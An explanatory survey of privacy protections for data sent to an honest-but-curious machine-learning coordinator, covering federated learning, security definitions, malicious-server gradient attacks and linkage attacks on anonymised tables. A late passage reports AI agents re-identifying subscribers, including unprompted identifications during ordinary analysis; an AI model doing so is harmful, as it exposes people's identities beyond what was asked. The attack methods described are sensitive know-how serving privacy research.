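# Protecting data sent to an honest-but-curious coordinator in machine learning: anonymisation, encryption, obfuscation and synthetic data

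## How data reaches a coordinator and what there is to hide

Many machine-learning systems collect data from people, devices or firms at one central party. *Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in IoT* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls the senders participants and the central party, which trains or runs the model, the coordinator. A participant may be a phone, a sensor or a hospital, and the coordinator is typically a cloud server. Participants want to benefit from the model without revealing everything in their data. Many researchers therefore look for ways to change the data before it leaves the participant, so that an honest-but-curious coordinator (one that follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it receives) can still train or run the model.

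A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input is a list of measurements called features. A classifier, the most common kind of model in this literature, outputs one of a fixed set of categories. Training adjusts the parameters on examples already labelled with the correct category, until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. Inference is the use of the trained model on new, unlabelled input. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled examples kept out of training. It is the usual measure of utility, meaning how well protected data still serves its purpose.

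Wearable sensors make a good running example. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *On Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning for Internet of Things*, describe a system in which wearables send body signals such as motion and heart rate to a server, which trains a classifier for activities like sitting, walking and climbing stairs. Real data of this kind exists. For the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *PAMAP2 Physical Activity Monitoring* (2012), nine people wore three motion sensors and a heart-rate monitor through 18 activities, including cycling and soccer. The features are the sensor readings over a short stretch of time, and the label is the name of the activity. If participant i holds Mᵢ pairs of features x and labels y, the coordinator looks for the parameters θ that minimise

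Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) Σⱼ loss(h(xᵢⱼ; θ), yᵢⱼ) + λ‖θ‖²

where h is the model, the loss measures how far its output is from the label, and the last term discourages extreme parameter values. The simplest way to solve this is to collect every x and y in plain form, and that is where the trouble starts. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the same signals can reveal a wearer's state of health and even which people have certain diseases.

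Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, predicted 21 health conditions from step counts alone. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The model reached 0.85 for diabetes, 0.83 for heart failure and stroke, and 0.73 on average. Ordinary logistic regression on hand-made step statistics averaged 0.71, so the inference needs no special model. AUROC overstates the danger for rare conditions. Only 1.4% of people in the data had angina, and at such rates even a model that ranks people fairly well produces many false alarms. A coordinator could therefore sort its users by likely risk far more reliably than it could diagnose any one of them. Wu and colleagues call step counts inherently privacy-preserving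 because they are coarser than raw motion signals, which is hard to reconcile with their results.

Richer signals support more inferences about people. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a model on 2.5 billion hours of data, including heart rate and walking gait, from about 162,000 consenting volunteers. They tested it on 57 health-related tasks, such as detecting a past diagnosis of hypertension, the use of beta-blockers and current pregnancy. A coordinator may put data to such uses even if it hadn't planned them when it began collecting. *Machine Learning Meets Data Modification* (Garofalo, Slokom and colleagues, 2022) describes this slow drift of data away from its original purpose as function creep, and interprets "curious" broadly enough to include neglect as well as greed.

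### Sending data or sending parameters

Participants can keep their data and send the coordinator only model parameters. Federated learning is the best-known design of this kind. In each round, the coordinator sends the current model to a random fraction of the participants, who retrain it on their own data and send back their updates. The coordinator averages the updates and starts the next round.

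The readings never leave the wearer's device, but the updates still carry information about them. Both Zheng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues cite a 2017 attack that used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, to produce typical examples of a participant's training data from the exchanged updates. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in IoT Systems* (2026) describes a defence in which participants encrypt their updates and the server adds them up without decrypting them. Parameter transmission therefore reduces exposure, but often still uses the same protective tools as data transmission.

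Federated learning is also demanding for small devices. *RockNet* (Gräfe, Mager and colleagues, 2025) explains that every participant needs enough memory to train the whole model, which restricts designers to smaller and often less accurate models. *FTTE* (2025) describes the capacity of microcontrollers and wearables as "often barely sufficient for inference". The rounds also repeat many times, over links that may be slow or intermittent.

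Jiang and colleagues measured the difference on 14 Raspberry Pi boards, each holding 4,285 training images of handwritten digits. With Crowd-ML, a scheme in which participants compute parameter updates locally, each board computed for 367 seconds and exchanged 117.2 MB. When the boards instead multiplied each image by a secret random matrix and sent the result once, they needed 0.96 seconds and 33.6 MB. This shifted work to the coordinator, where training time rose from about one second to 928 seconds. Jiang and colleagues designed the matrix method, and the two schemes trained different kinds of model, so their accuracies (95.58% for the matrix method, 91.28% for Crowd-ML) are not a fair comparison. The difference in models is less likely to explain the gap in the boards' computing time, since Crowd-ML was training the simpler model.

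In 2019, Zheng and colleagues called neural-network training largely infeasible for the small devices of the Internet of Things (IoT), the networked sensors and appliances their survey covered. Hardware and software have since improved, and in *PULSE*, Campana, Salami and colleagues (2026) ran training on a wearable with 256 KB of memory. Their complete program takes 149.8 KiB, and one session of local training uses about 43 millijoules. But they first trained the model's encoder, the part that condenses raw signals, centrally on representative data, so a central party still needed somebody's readings. The devices then learn from other wearers nearby, because Campana and colleagues consider the frequent rounds of federated learning a poor fit for wearables. Gräfe and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on 20 microcontrollers by splitting one model among them. Their devices share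 data freely with one another, which is reasonable inside a single factory or home but unacceptable among strangers.

Training on weak devices is therefore possible today, within limits, but sending data still uses fewer of the device's resources when the model is large. For inference, there is also a commercial reason to send data. A model's owner may refuse to release it, so anyone who wants to use it has to send data in some form.

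### Four families of protection

For systems that send training data, Zheng and colleagues sort the existing protections into four families according to what happens to the data before the coordinator gets it:

- Anonymisation removes or alters whatever ties a record to a person, and leaves the measurements needed for training as they were.
- Cryptographic methods encrypt the data, in the more useful cases so that the coordinator can compute on it without reading it.
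- Obfuscation transforms the data by adding random noise, multiplying it by a random matrix or passing it through a generative model.
- Data synthesis fits a generative model to the real records and produces artificial ones that resemble them.

They treat inference separately. There they found only cryptographic approaches to discuss, and added a small obfuscating neural network of their own, ObfNet.

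Other surveys divide the field differently. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) also uses four categories: perturbation, distributed learning, cryptographic protocols and generative models. It has no separate category for anonymisation. Garofalo and colleagues leave out cryptography and classify methods by whether they coarsen, distort or replace the data. The 2019 division is useful in practice because it separates methods that fail in different ways. For instance, outside information undoes anonymisation, whereas a secret matrix is at risk once the coordinator obtains matching pairs of original and transformed records.

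Zheng and colleagues also note that some of these methods come from data publishing, where one trusted curator holds everybody's records and releases a safer version. Without such a curator, a wearer who holds only her own heart-rate trace cannot make it indistinguishable from the traces of nine strangers.

### What a participant may want to hide

A record holds several secrets at once, and a method can protect one of them while leaving the rest in plain view. In the wearable system they are:

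- identity: whose readings these are;
- links between records: whether Monday's run and Tuesday's walk came from the same wearer;
- attribute values: particular facts such as age, resting heart rate or an illness, whether the record states them or the coordinator infers them;
- raw form: the data as captured, here the readable heart-rate trace;
- labels: the activity names that accompany the readings in training;
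- membership: whether a given person's records were in the training data at all;
- the result: the answer the model produces at inference.

The signal from a wearable device can identify the wearer even after the name is deleted. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 studies in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense* and found that correct identification rates were typically 86 to 100%. Between 1 and 300 seconds of recording could be enough, even from sensors not usually thought of as identifying, such as electrocardiograms. The review pools attacks with studies of authentication, where the system is supposed to recognise the wearer, so an attacker may not achieve those rates. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Rahmani (2025) assumed an attacker with only partial knowledge and still re-identified people with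 85% accuracy in data from 109 participants.

The same property undermines attempts to break the links between records. Jiang and colleagues suggest sending each sample in a separate session over an anonymous network and randomly mixing all participants' transmissions, so that the coordinator cannot group samples by network address or arrival time. The coordinator can still try to group them by heartbeat if the data it receives shows the heartbeat clearly enough.

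Hiding the raw form of data may not hide the attribute values that can be inferred from it. Jiang and colleagues protect the raw form because it contains the private information, and they measure protection by the coordinator's error in estimating the original readings. A large error means that nobody can read the original trace. But the scheme relies on a classifier recognising activities from the scrambled data, and a classifier might also be able to recognise illness from it. To train one, the coordinator would need scrambled examples from people whose illness it already knew about, which is a real obstacle but a different one from being unable to reconstruct the trace.

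Jiang and colleagues leave labels unprotected because participants contribute them willingly. This is easier to accept for a label like "walking" than for "stressed", which is itself sensitive. Recognising stress was one of the tasks on which Campana and colleagues tested their system. The result at inference can be equally sensitive, and the coordinator learns it by computing it, unless the whole computation runs on encrypted data and only the participant can decrypt the answer. Whether someone's records were in the training set matters most when the set covers a particular group, such as cardiac patients, because membership then suggests that the person has a heart condition.

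### What protection costs

Protecting data can reduce accuracy and require more computation and communication. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, secret random matrices lowered test accuracy from 98.7% to 95.5% on handwritten digits with 100 participants, and from 95% to 80.6% on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles with a single participant.

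Zheng and colleagues rate the computation required as low for adding noise or multiplying by a matrix, medium for running or training a neural network, and high for homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A Raspberry Pi in the same benchmark took 0.16 seconds to multiply 714 images by a secret matrix and 116 hours to encrypt them. It also matters which device does the computing, because a battery-powered sensor has less computing time to spare than a data centre.

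Protecting data can increase the amount sent, either because the method needs repeated rounds of communication, as in federated learning, or because the protected data is larger than the original. Under the default settings of one encryption scheme that Jiang and colleagues examined, a four-byte integer becomes 65,536 bytes, so 1 MB of training data becomes roughly 16.4 GB. Multiplying the data by a matrix doesn't enlarge it and can even compress it. In Jiang and colleagues' own benchmark, encrypted images took up only about three times the space of matrix-multiplied ones, so the increase depends heavily on the encryption scheme.

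### Hiding data from the trainer and from the model's users

Keeping data from the party that trains a model is a different problem from keeping it from the people who later use the model. The two are easy to confuse because differential privacy, a bound on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, is used for both. In what Jiang and colleagues call differentially private machine learning, the trainer sees every record in plain form and adds noise during training so that users of the finished model cannot recover the records. If a server trains this way on raw heart-rate traces, the wearers have no protection from the server itself, because it still holds the traces.

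Encrypting or scrambling the traces before sending them does not by itself stop the finished model from leaking facts about its training data. Garofalo and colleagues describe users who query a model without seeing its internals and analyse the answers to infer whether a target's data was in the training set.

Other participants can also be curious. In *Federated Learning of Nonlinear Temporal Dynamics with Graph Attention-based Cross-Client Interpretability* (2026), participants may add noise to what they send to protect it from the coordinator. The coordinator may limit the size of what it sends back and add noise to it, so that one participant cannot infer another's contribution. A deployment can use either or both mechanisms, depending on whom the participants distrust.

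## What an honest-but-curious coordinator may do

An electricity supplier that reads smart meters is in much the same position as a server that collects heart-rate traces. The meters send a measurement every 15 or 30 minutes, and the series can reveal how the residents live. The supplier is unlikely to forge messages, but it may well study the readings. Paverd, Martin and Brown built their definition of an honest-but-curious adversary around this case in *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*. In cryptography, an "adversary" is whichever party the protection has to hold against, and the word implies no ill will. Their adversary takes part legitimately in a protocol (the agreed rules for who sends what to whom), follows those rules, and tries to learn all it can from the messages addressed to it. It sends no false messages and cannot eavesdrop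 on other people's channels.

Paverd and colleagues write what the adversary knows as a set, its view:

V = Init ∪ Recv ∪ Ded

Init is what the coordinator knew at the start, such as a public register or the range of a sensor. Recv is every message it has received, and Ded is what it can deduce from the rest. If two messages contain an item that only one other participant knows, the coordinator can link both messages to that participant. If a wearer's encryption method always turns the same reading into the same ciphertext (the encrypted form of a message), the coordinator can tell from two identical ciphertexts that a reading occurred twice, even though it cannot read either one.

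The coordinator's view grows with every run. A promise to delete records does not shrink it, because the definition does not allow for forgetting. The analysis also covers only what is in the protocol's description. Paverd and colleagues point out that a real implementation may add an IP address or device identifier that is not in the description.

### Security by simulation

A list of deductions can show that a protocol leaks, but it cannot rule out a deduction that nobody has thought of. Cryptographers therefore use a more general test, which *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) introduces with plain encryption. The test compares a coordinator that receives an encrypted reading with one that receives only the length of the message. Both have the same prior knowledge, such as the normal range of a human pulse, so what the coordinator already knew does not count as a leak. The encryption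 is secure if the second coordinator can learn almost as much as the first.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any efficient attack that extracts some fact from the ciphertext.
2. Build a simulator, a program that never sees the ciphertext. It makes up a key and encrypts a string of zeros of the right length.
3. Run the attack on this fake.
4. If the attack did noticeably worse on the fake, it would be a way to tell an encrypted reading from encrypted zeros, which good encryption prevents. So the attack does about as well without the ciphertext, and the ciphertext gave nothing away.

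In a joint computation the coordinator also has an input and receives an output, and the simulator gets both. Lindell's version of the view contains the coordinator's input, its random choices and the messages it received. It needs no separate entry for deductions, since anyone holding the rest can work them out. Write x for the coordinator's input, y for the participants' data and f(x, y) for the result that the coordinator should obtain. The protocol is secure against an honest-but-curious coordinator if there is an efficient simulator S such that, for all x and y,

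S(x, f(x, y)) ≈ view(x, y)

where ≈ means that no efficient procedure can tell the two apart, except with negligible probability. If the coordinator could have produced everything it saw from its own input and output, then the messages taught it nothing further.

This short form, with a separate check that the result is correct, is enough when the inputs determine the result, but not when the computation involves chance. In Lindell's example, two parties should each receive an independent random sample of their pooled records, but a faulty protocol gives both the same sample. Each view looks acceptable by itself, yet each party knows exactly which records the other received. The full definition therefore compares the view together with all parties' outputs.

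### What a secure sum gives away

Suppose Ana and Ben want to know how far they ran in total this week without telling each other their own distances. A perfectly secure protocol gives them both the answer, 50 km. Ana ran 31 km, so she subtracts and learns that Ben ran 19 km.

The protocol still passes the test. The simulator for Ana's side receives her input, 31, and her output, 50, so it can work out Ben's 19 as easily as she can and produce a convincing set of messages. Simulation security limits what leaks during the computation but not what the result reveals, so a better protocol would not help Ben.

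Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, therefore separate the problem of which functions are safe to compute from the problem of how to compute them without revealing anything more. Other outputs leak less than a two-person sum, but still leak something. An auction that announces only the winning bid still reveals that every other bid was lower. When two parties with equally many numbers compute the median of the combined set, a party whose numbers are all above the median learns that all of the other's numbers are smaller than its own.

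Adding more people to a total helps protect each person's number only while they keep their numbers to themselves. If nine of ten runners pool their distances, they can subtract them from the total and recover the tenth. Even without pooling, a coordinator that gets the sum for ten people and later the sum for nine of them can subtract one from the other to recover the missing person's number.

In machine learning the output is often a trained model, and the same subtraction can work on it. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes organisations that each adjust the final layer of a shared public model on their own data and then combine the adjustments. If the released model is an average with public weights, all but one of the organisations can together subtract their own contributions and recover the last one. They can also subtract their own counts from the total number of examples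 per category to find how many the remaining organisation holds.

The system keeps the combined layer and the totals permanently encrypted and returns only the predicted category to whoever asks. It withholds the numerical scores because the layer is linear, so a client that receives scores for inputs of its own choosing can solve for the whole layer after d + 1 answers, where d is the number of features. The system also caps the number of queries per client. With these protections, it keeps 85 to 96% of the accuracy of an openly released model, and one query takes between 56 and 255 seconds even with a graphics processor. A more common remedy, which needs less computation, is to add noise to the output before releasing it. Differential privacy limits how much such an output can reveal.

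### Assumptions that papers add or leave out

The phrase "honest-but-curious" describes how a party behaves, but doesn't specify which party is meant, whom it talks to or what else it knows. In *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, the server is fully trusted and some of the clients (the participants in federated learning) are curious. Two methods can therefore both be secure against "honest-but-curious adversaries" but protect against different parties.

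Papers differ widely in how much collusion they allow. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes an honest-but-curious server and honest clients who do not collude with it, which it calls the standard assumption for encrypted federated learning. Its security depends on this assumption because one leader generates a single secret key and gives it to every client, so any client who passed the key to the server would let it decrypt everyone's updates. *VFEFL* (2025) allows clients to collude as long as at least two stay honest. If only one were honest, the others could subtract their own updates from the sum to recover that client's. Kanpak and colleagues split the key so that decryption needs a minimum number of clients, and they allow the server to collude with any smaller group. In their implementation the minimum is all of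 the clients, so one honest client can prevent decryption. Jiang and colleagues also want a participant's data to stay safe when every other participant colludes with the coordinator, so each participant generates its own secret matrix.

Side knowledge is harder to specify. Lindell and Pinkas model it as an extra input, since an adversary may know part of the data, or at least which values are unlikely. A secure protocol reveals only the output, but an adversary may be able to combine that with side knowledge to infer private data. For example, a coordinator that already knows nine of ten distances can calculate the tenth from the total. Differential privacy is usually analysed against an attacker who knows every record but one. According to *Passive and active attackers in noiseless privacy* (2019), this often overestimates real attackers and leads to more noise than necessary. The paper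 also distinguishes an attacker who knows some of the data from one who can also control some of it, which matters if a coordinator can enrol its own participants.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that the coordinator holds no known input-output pairs (original records matched with their transformed versions) from participants who don't collude. They reason that the coordinator can't access data stored on the device, and that the channel carries only transformed samples and their labels. An earlier scheme fails this condition because its participants transform public vectors on request, so a coordinator can choose vectors that expose the secret matrix. Even without such requests, the coordinator could get original records from another source. A wearer may have uploaded raw readings before the protection was installed, or a clinic may hold a recording of the same heartbeat and share it.

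A coordinator can also keep everything it receives and analyse it together, which can reveal more than any single message. Kanpak and colleagues cite a membership inference attack tuned to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members. From one snapshot of a participant's model update, it correctly identified 0.18% of members, little better than chance. When the attacker combined the updates from many rounds, it identified 25.3%.

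A coordinator that stores encrypted data can also wait for better tools to attack it. Most encryption relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have not proved to be, and Lindell and Pinkas distinguish protocols of this kind from those that are secure against unlimited computing power. Protocols of the second kind need private channels between the honest parties, and they cannot handle every computation when half or more of the parties may be corrupt. A security proof that covers only today's efficient attacks may not protect data that stays sensitive for a lifetime, such as a diagnosis.

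### Covert and malicious parties

A malicious party may do anything, such as send false messages, substitute a different input, or stop early once it has its own result. Protocols that withstand malicious parties exist for any computation, but they have historically been far less efficient than those for honest-but-curious parties.

The difference matters because a small deviation can break a protocol. Lindell shows this with oblivious transfer, a building block in which a sender holds two bits and a receiver obtains the one it chooses without the sender learning which. The receiver sends two random-looking numbers. It computes one by applying a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so it knows the starting value. It picks the other directly, so it does not know what starting value would produce it. The sender reverses the function with a secret key and uses each starting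 value to mask one of the bits. The receiver can remove only the mask made from the starting value it knows.

This protocol is provably secure against an honest-but-curious receiver. A dishonest receiver can compute both numbers the first way and unmask both bits. The sender cannot detect this because the two numbers look random in either case.

Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* defines an adversary between honest-but-curious and malicious. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to be caught. Examples are companies and political institutions, whose honesty can't be taken for granted but for whom exposure would be embarrassing and expensive. The protocol must detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation. The other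 party picks one at random to be opened for inspection and uses the other, so a party that corrupts one copy is caught half the time. With ten copies, the deterrence factor rises to 9/10.

In the weakest variant of the definition, the basic version takes only twice the work and bandwidth of a standard protocol for honest-but-curious parties. But it only makes cheating risky, and a cheat who escapes detection may learn the other side's private data. At a deterrence factor of one half, a party that cheats in ten independent runs has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection every time. That should deter a company with a brand to protect, but perhaps not someone who needs to succeed only once.

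### What a server gains by departing from the protocol

*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) measures the difference between a curious server and a dishonest one in federated learning. Each user sends the server a gradient, which is the change in the model's parameters calculated from that user's records. Each neuron in the model's first layer computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A neuron's gradient is a blend of the records that gave it a positive sum. If only one record did, the gradient is a scaled copy of that record, and the server can work out the scale from another part of the same gradient.

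With ordinary weights this happens by accident. A dishonest server can make it happen more often by sending out a model in which the negative weights slightly outweigh the positive ones, so that each neuron responds to very few records. Boenisch and colleagues compared the two servers on batches of 100 records with 1,000 neurons, and counted only records that the server recovered exactly:

| Data | Server follows the protocol | Server alters the weights |
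|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6% | 54% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 26% | 54% |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 46% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25% | 65% |

The dishonest server recovered roughly twice as many photographs as the honest one, and about nine times as many digits. The honest server's results, in the middle column, are arguably more troubling because they require no misconduct. With batches of 20 film reviews, the honest server recovered 90% of the reviews and the dishonest one recovered all of them.

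The attack works best when the server sees each user's gradient separately. Averaging gradients over 20 batches of digits cut the recovery rate from 54% to 2%. Layers that compress the input also blur the recovered inputs. But the altered weights for photographs were distributed almost exactly like ordinary random ones, so a user who inspected them would probably notice nothing odd. The server can also target a few users in a few rounds and still train a good model with everyone else.

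Later work keeps the same setting but gives the attacker fewer advantages. *No More Guessing* (2026) considers a server that changes the parameters but not the architecture, and has no information about the data except the bounds of the input features. Clients still apply whatever model they receive without checking it.

Much of this power comes from the coordinator's ability to send something first. A coordinator that only receives one batch of transformed records has less to tamper with, so sending data has an advantage that is mostly unrelated to how much computation it requires.

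### Is the assumption realistic?

One argument for assuming that a coordinator is honest-but-curious is that it can be held accountable. Paverd and colleagues argue that regulation, audits, oversight and concern for its reputation all limit what an energy supplier can do, so modelling it as an unrestricted attacker would be unrealistic. A coordinator that wants an accurate classifier also has good reason not to corrupt the training. Researchers have largely accepted the assumption. *SMTFL* (2025) observes that most studies treat both clients and server as honest-but-curious, or treat only the clients as malicious.

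Lindell, who has done much to formalise the model, calls it "a very weak adversary model". A party may be able to break a protocol completely just by choosing its random numbers non-randomly. Lindell notes that designers often use the model as a first step towards something stronger. He finds it adequate when the parties essentially trust each other and want to be sure that no record of their input ends up elsewhere, but a wearer and a distant cloud company do not obviously have that trust.

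The argument from reputation is also weaker than its defenders need, because fear of exposure deters only deviations that somebody could detect. Aumann and Lindell built detection into their protocol for this reason. The dishonest receiver in oblivious transfer leaves no trace, and the altered weights leave very little. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, a dishonest server could ask the clients to decrypt any ciphertext, including a piece of the secret model, and the clients could not tell this from a legitimate request. Kanpak and colleagues therefore assume an honest server, and they prove that this assumption is unavoidable in any design where clients decrypt whatever the server sends them. The server's self-interest doesn't rule out attacks either, because it can attack a handful of users without harming its classifier.

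Audits are a better reason to trust the coordinator, provided that they cover the software that is actually running. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes running the server's part on trusted hardware and letting clients audit it, so that they can check the server's behaviour instead of assuming it is honest. The paper also points to a weakness in any rule that "at least two clients must be honest". A malicious server that chooses who takes part can fill a round with fake clients. If only one real client is among them, the server can subtract the fake clients' values from the secure sum and recover the real client's contribution. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and requires only that one of them, no matter which, be honest.

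The coordinator's intentions are only part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues list inadvertent leaks and outside attacks alongside deliberate misuse by the provider, and Boenisch and colleagues add rogue employees. Lindell and Pinkas note that a single mole with access to intelligence agencies' pooled files could expose an overwhelming number of sources. A court may also order a company to hand over its records, and a new owner of the archive may not feel bound by the previous owner's promises.

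Some of these events damage the assumption more than others. A thief who copies the database, a court that demands stored files and a buyer who inherits them get at most the coordinator's view. The honest-but-curious model describes them fairly well, and data that was properly protected before it was sent stays protected, as long as no participant's secrets leak with it. An intruder who takes control of the running server, an insider who can change its code or a legal order to alter the software can make the coordinator depart from the protocol. A proof of security against honest-but-curious parties then gives no guarantee for data that participants send afterwards.

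Participants may not find out when a coordinator stops being honest-but-curious. Lindell and Pinkas warn against deploying a plausible method and replacing it later if it turns out to be too weak, because nobody can reverse a breach of privacy. Trusting a coordinator carries the same risk, since it already has the data by the time its behaviour disproves the assumption.

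## Anonymising tables of records

Anonymising a table starts with deleting the names, but people can often still be identified from quasi-identifiers. These are attributes such as age or postcode that do not identify anyone on their own but may in combination. Cohen (2022) reports in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that 44% of people in the 2010 US census were unique by census block, age and sex.

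In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney gave the best-known demonstration of a linkage attack, which matches nameless records to a source with names. The Group Insurance Commission in Massachusetts had released the records of about 135,000 patients without their names. Sweeney matched these to the voter register of the city of Cambridge, using the date of birth, ZIP code and gender in both files, and found the hospital record of the state's governor, William Weld. An attacker needed only the register, which cost $20, as El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) recount in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*.

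### k-anonymity and its refinements

Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998 as a defence. A curator who holds the whole table removes the direct identifiers, such as names, and decides which attributes an outsider might know. The curator then generalises these quasi-identifiers (replaces them with something broader, such as an age range) or suppresses them, until every combination belongs to at least k records. If Q is the set of quasi-identifiers and yᵢ(Q) is what the published record i shows for them, the condition for every i is

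|{ j : yⱼ(Q) = yᵢ(Q) }| ≥ k

A common choice is k = 5. In the example below k is 3, and the curator publishes only the last three columns:

| Age | Postcode | Published age | Published postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 4711 | 30–39 | 471* | diabetes |
| 34 | 4713 | 30–39 | 471* | diabetes |
| 38 | 4716 | 30–39 | 471* | diabetes |
| 52 | 4802 | 50–59 | 480* | heart failure |
| 55 | 4805 | 50–59 | 480* | angina |
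| 57 | 4809 | 50–59 | 480* | asthma |

Suppose a coordinator knows that Ana is in the table, is 34 and lives in postcode 4713. It can't tell which of the first three records is hers, but all three list diabetes, so it learns that she has diabetes. This is a homogeneity attack. Ben, who is 57 and lives in 4809, is in a group with more varied diagnoses. But if the coordinator has seen a certificate that his heart is healthy, it can infer that he has asthma. This is a background-knowledge attack. Zheng and colleagues list both attacks among the main limitations of anonymisation.

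ℓ-diversity deals with Ana's problem by requiring the sensitive values in each group to be well spread. In its simplest form, every group must contain at least ℓ different values. Ana's group has one and Ben's has three. Yet Ben's group still gives something away: half the people in the table have diabetes, and anyone can see that he does not.

t-closeness therefore compares each group with the whole table. The distribution of diagnoses in a group must lie within a distance t of the distribution overall. If any two different diagnoses count as equally far apart, the distance is

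½ Σ |share in the group − share in the table|

For Ana's group this is ½ (½ + ⅙ + ⅙ + ⅙) = ½, and for Ben's it is also ½. The lowest value possible with two groups of three is ⅓, with two diabetics in one group and one in the other. This grouping mixes people in their thirties with people in their fifties, which makes the published ages much less informative.

The same thing happens in real tables. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) reports that in tests on census records, the average group size was 45 when k was 10. Adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised the average to nearly 1,300.

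Even groups of that size don't protect someone who appears in two releases. If one hospital's table narrows Ben's diagnosis to heart failure, angina or asthma, and another's narrows it to asthma, diabetes or migraine, anyone with both tables knows he has asthma. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* found considerable breaches from such intersections under k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness. A coordinator that collects a new table every month holds many overlapping releases.

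### Linkage attacks since Sweeney

Sweeney could not be certain of her match, since another man in Cambridge might have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how likely she was to be right. They fitted a statistical model to a sample of the population and used it to estimate p, the chance that a random person has a given combination of attributes. The chance that nobody else among n people has it is then

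(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that Weld was the only person with his combination of attributes was 58%. A match can also be correct by luck when two or three people share the attributes, so the chance that a match to him was correct was 77%. That would have risen to 99.8% if the records had also included his number of children (five).

Rocher and colleagues estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. This weakens the common argument that publishing only a sample lets anyone deny that a record is theirs, because the true match may be someone outside the sample. Their model can estimate how likely a matching record is to be unique, and therefore how plausible that denial is. After training on a 1% sample of US census data, it was wrong about only 5% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique.

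Demographic attributes are few, and a careful curator can coarsen them. Records of behaviour are harder to protect because they contain so many attributes. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find her record. Their method has two steps:

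1. Score every record by how closely its ratings and dates agree with what the attacker knows. Agreement on a film that few people have rated counts for more.
2. Compare the best score with the second best, and accept the match only if the gap is more than 1.5 standard deviations.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68%. For most of the rest, few candidates remained. Picking one record out of the whole file takes about 19 bits of information, and the attacker was then only about 3 bits short, which leaves roughly eight candidates.

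In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov also matched some records to public profiles on the film site IMDb, but they used only a few dozen profiles and present this as a proof of concept. Netflix had not k-anonymised the ratings, and doing so would hardly have helped. An attacker may know about any film, so every column is a potential quasi-identifier. The ratings could then be k-anonymised only by making whole viewing histories alike, which would destroy most of the information the contest needed.

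Such attacks used to require an expert. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the Netflix task with plain-language instructions and no specialised algorithm. Each agent had to find one person among 1,000 subscribers from a few of that person's ratings, with dates shifted by up to 21 days and about half the ratings altered by a star. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, but its results varied widely between runs. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. Both AI models have since been superseded.

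Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark that pairs anonymous sources with named ones, and found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases where the task was an ordinary analysis. A coordinator that gives its archive to such an agent could re-identify participants unintentionally.

Identifying someone in a pool of 1,000 is easier than in a large user base. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) shows how fast accuracy can fall as the pool grows. A technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Other techniques lose much less accuracy, so a small test reveals little about performance in a larger pool without such a forecast.

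### What defenders of de-identification reply

Defenders of anonymisation argue that most successful attacks hit data that nobody had anonymised properly. El Emam and colleagues found 14 published attacks, which re-identified 26% of records on average, with a confidence interval from 5 to 48%. Only two of the 14 were on data de-identified to an existing standard, and one of those, on health data, succeeded for 0.013% of records. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) discloses the authors' commercial interest in the question, as all four consult on de-identification and El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics.

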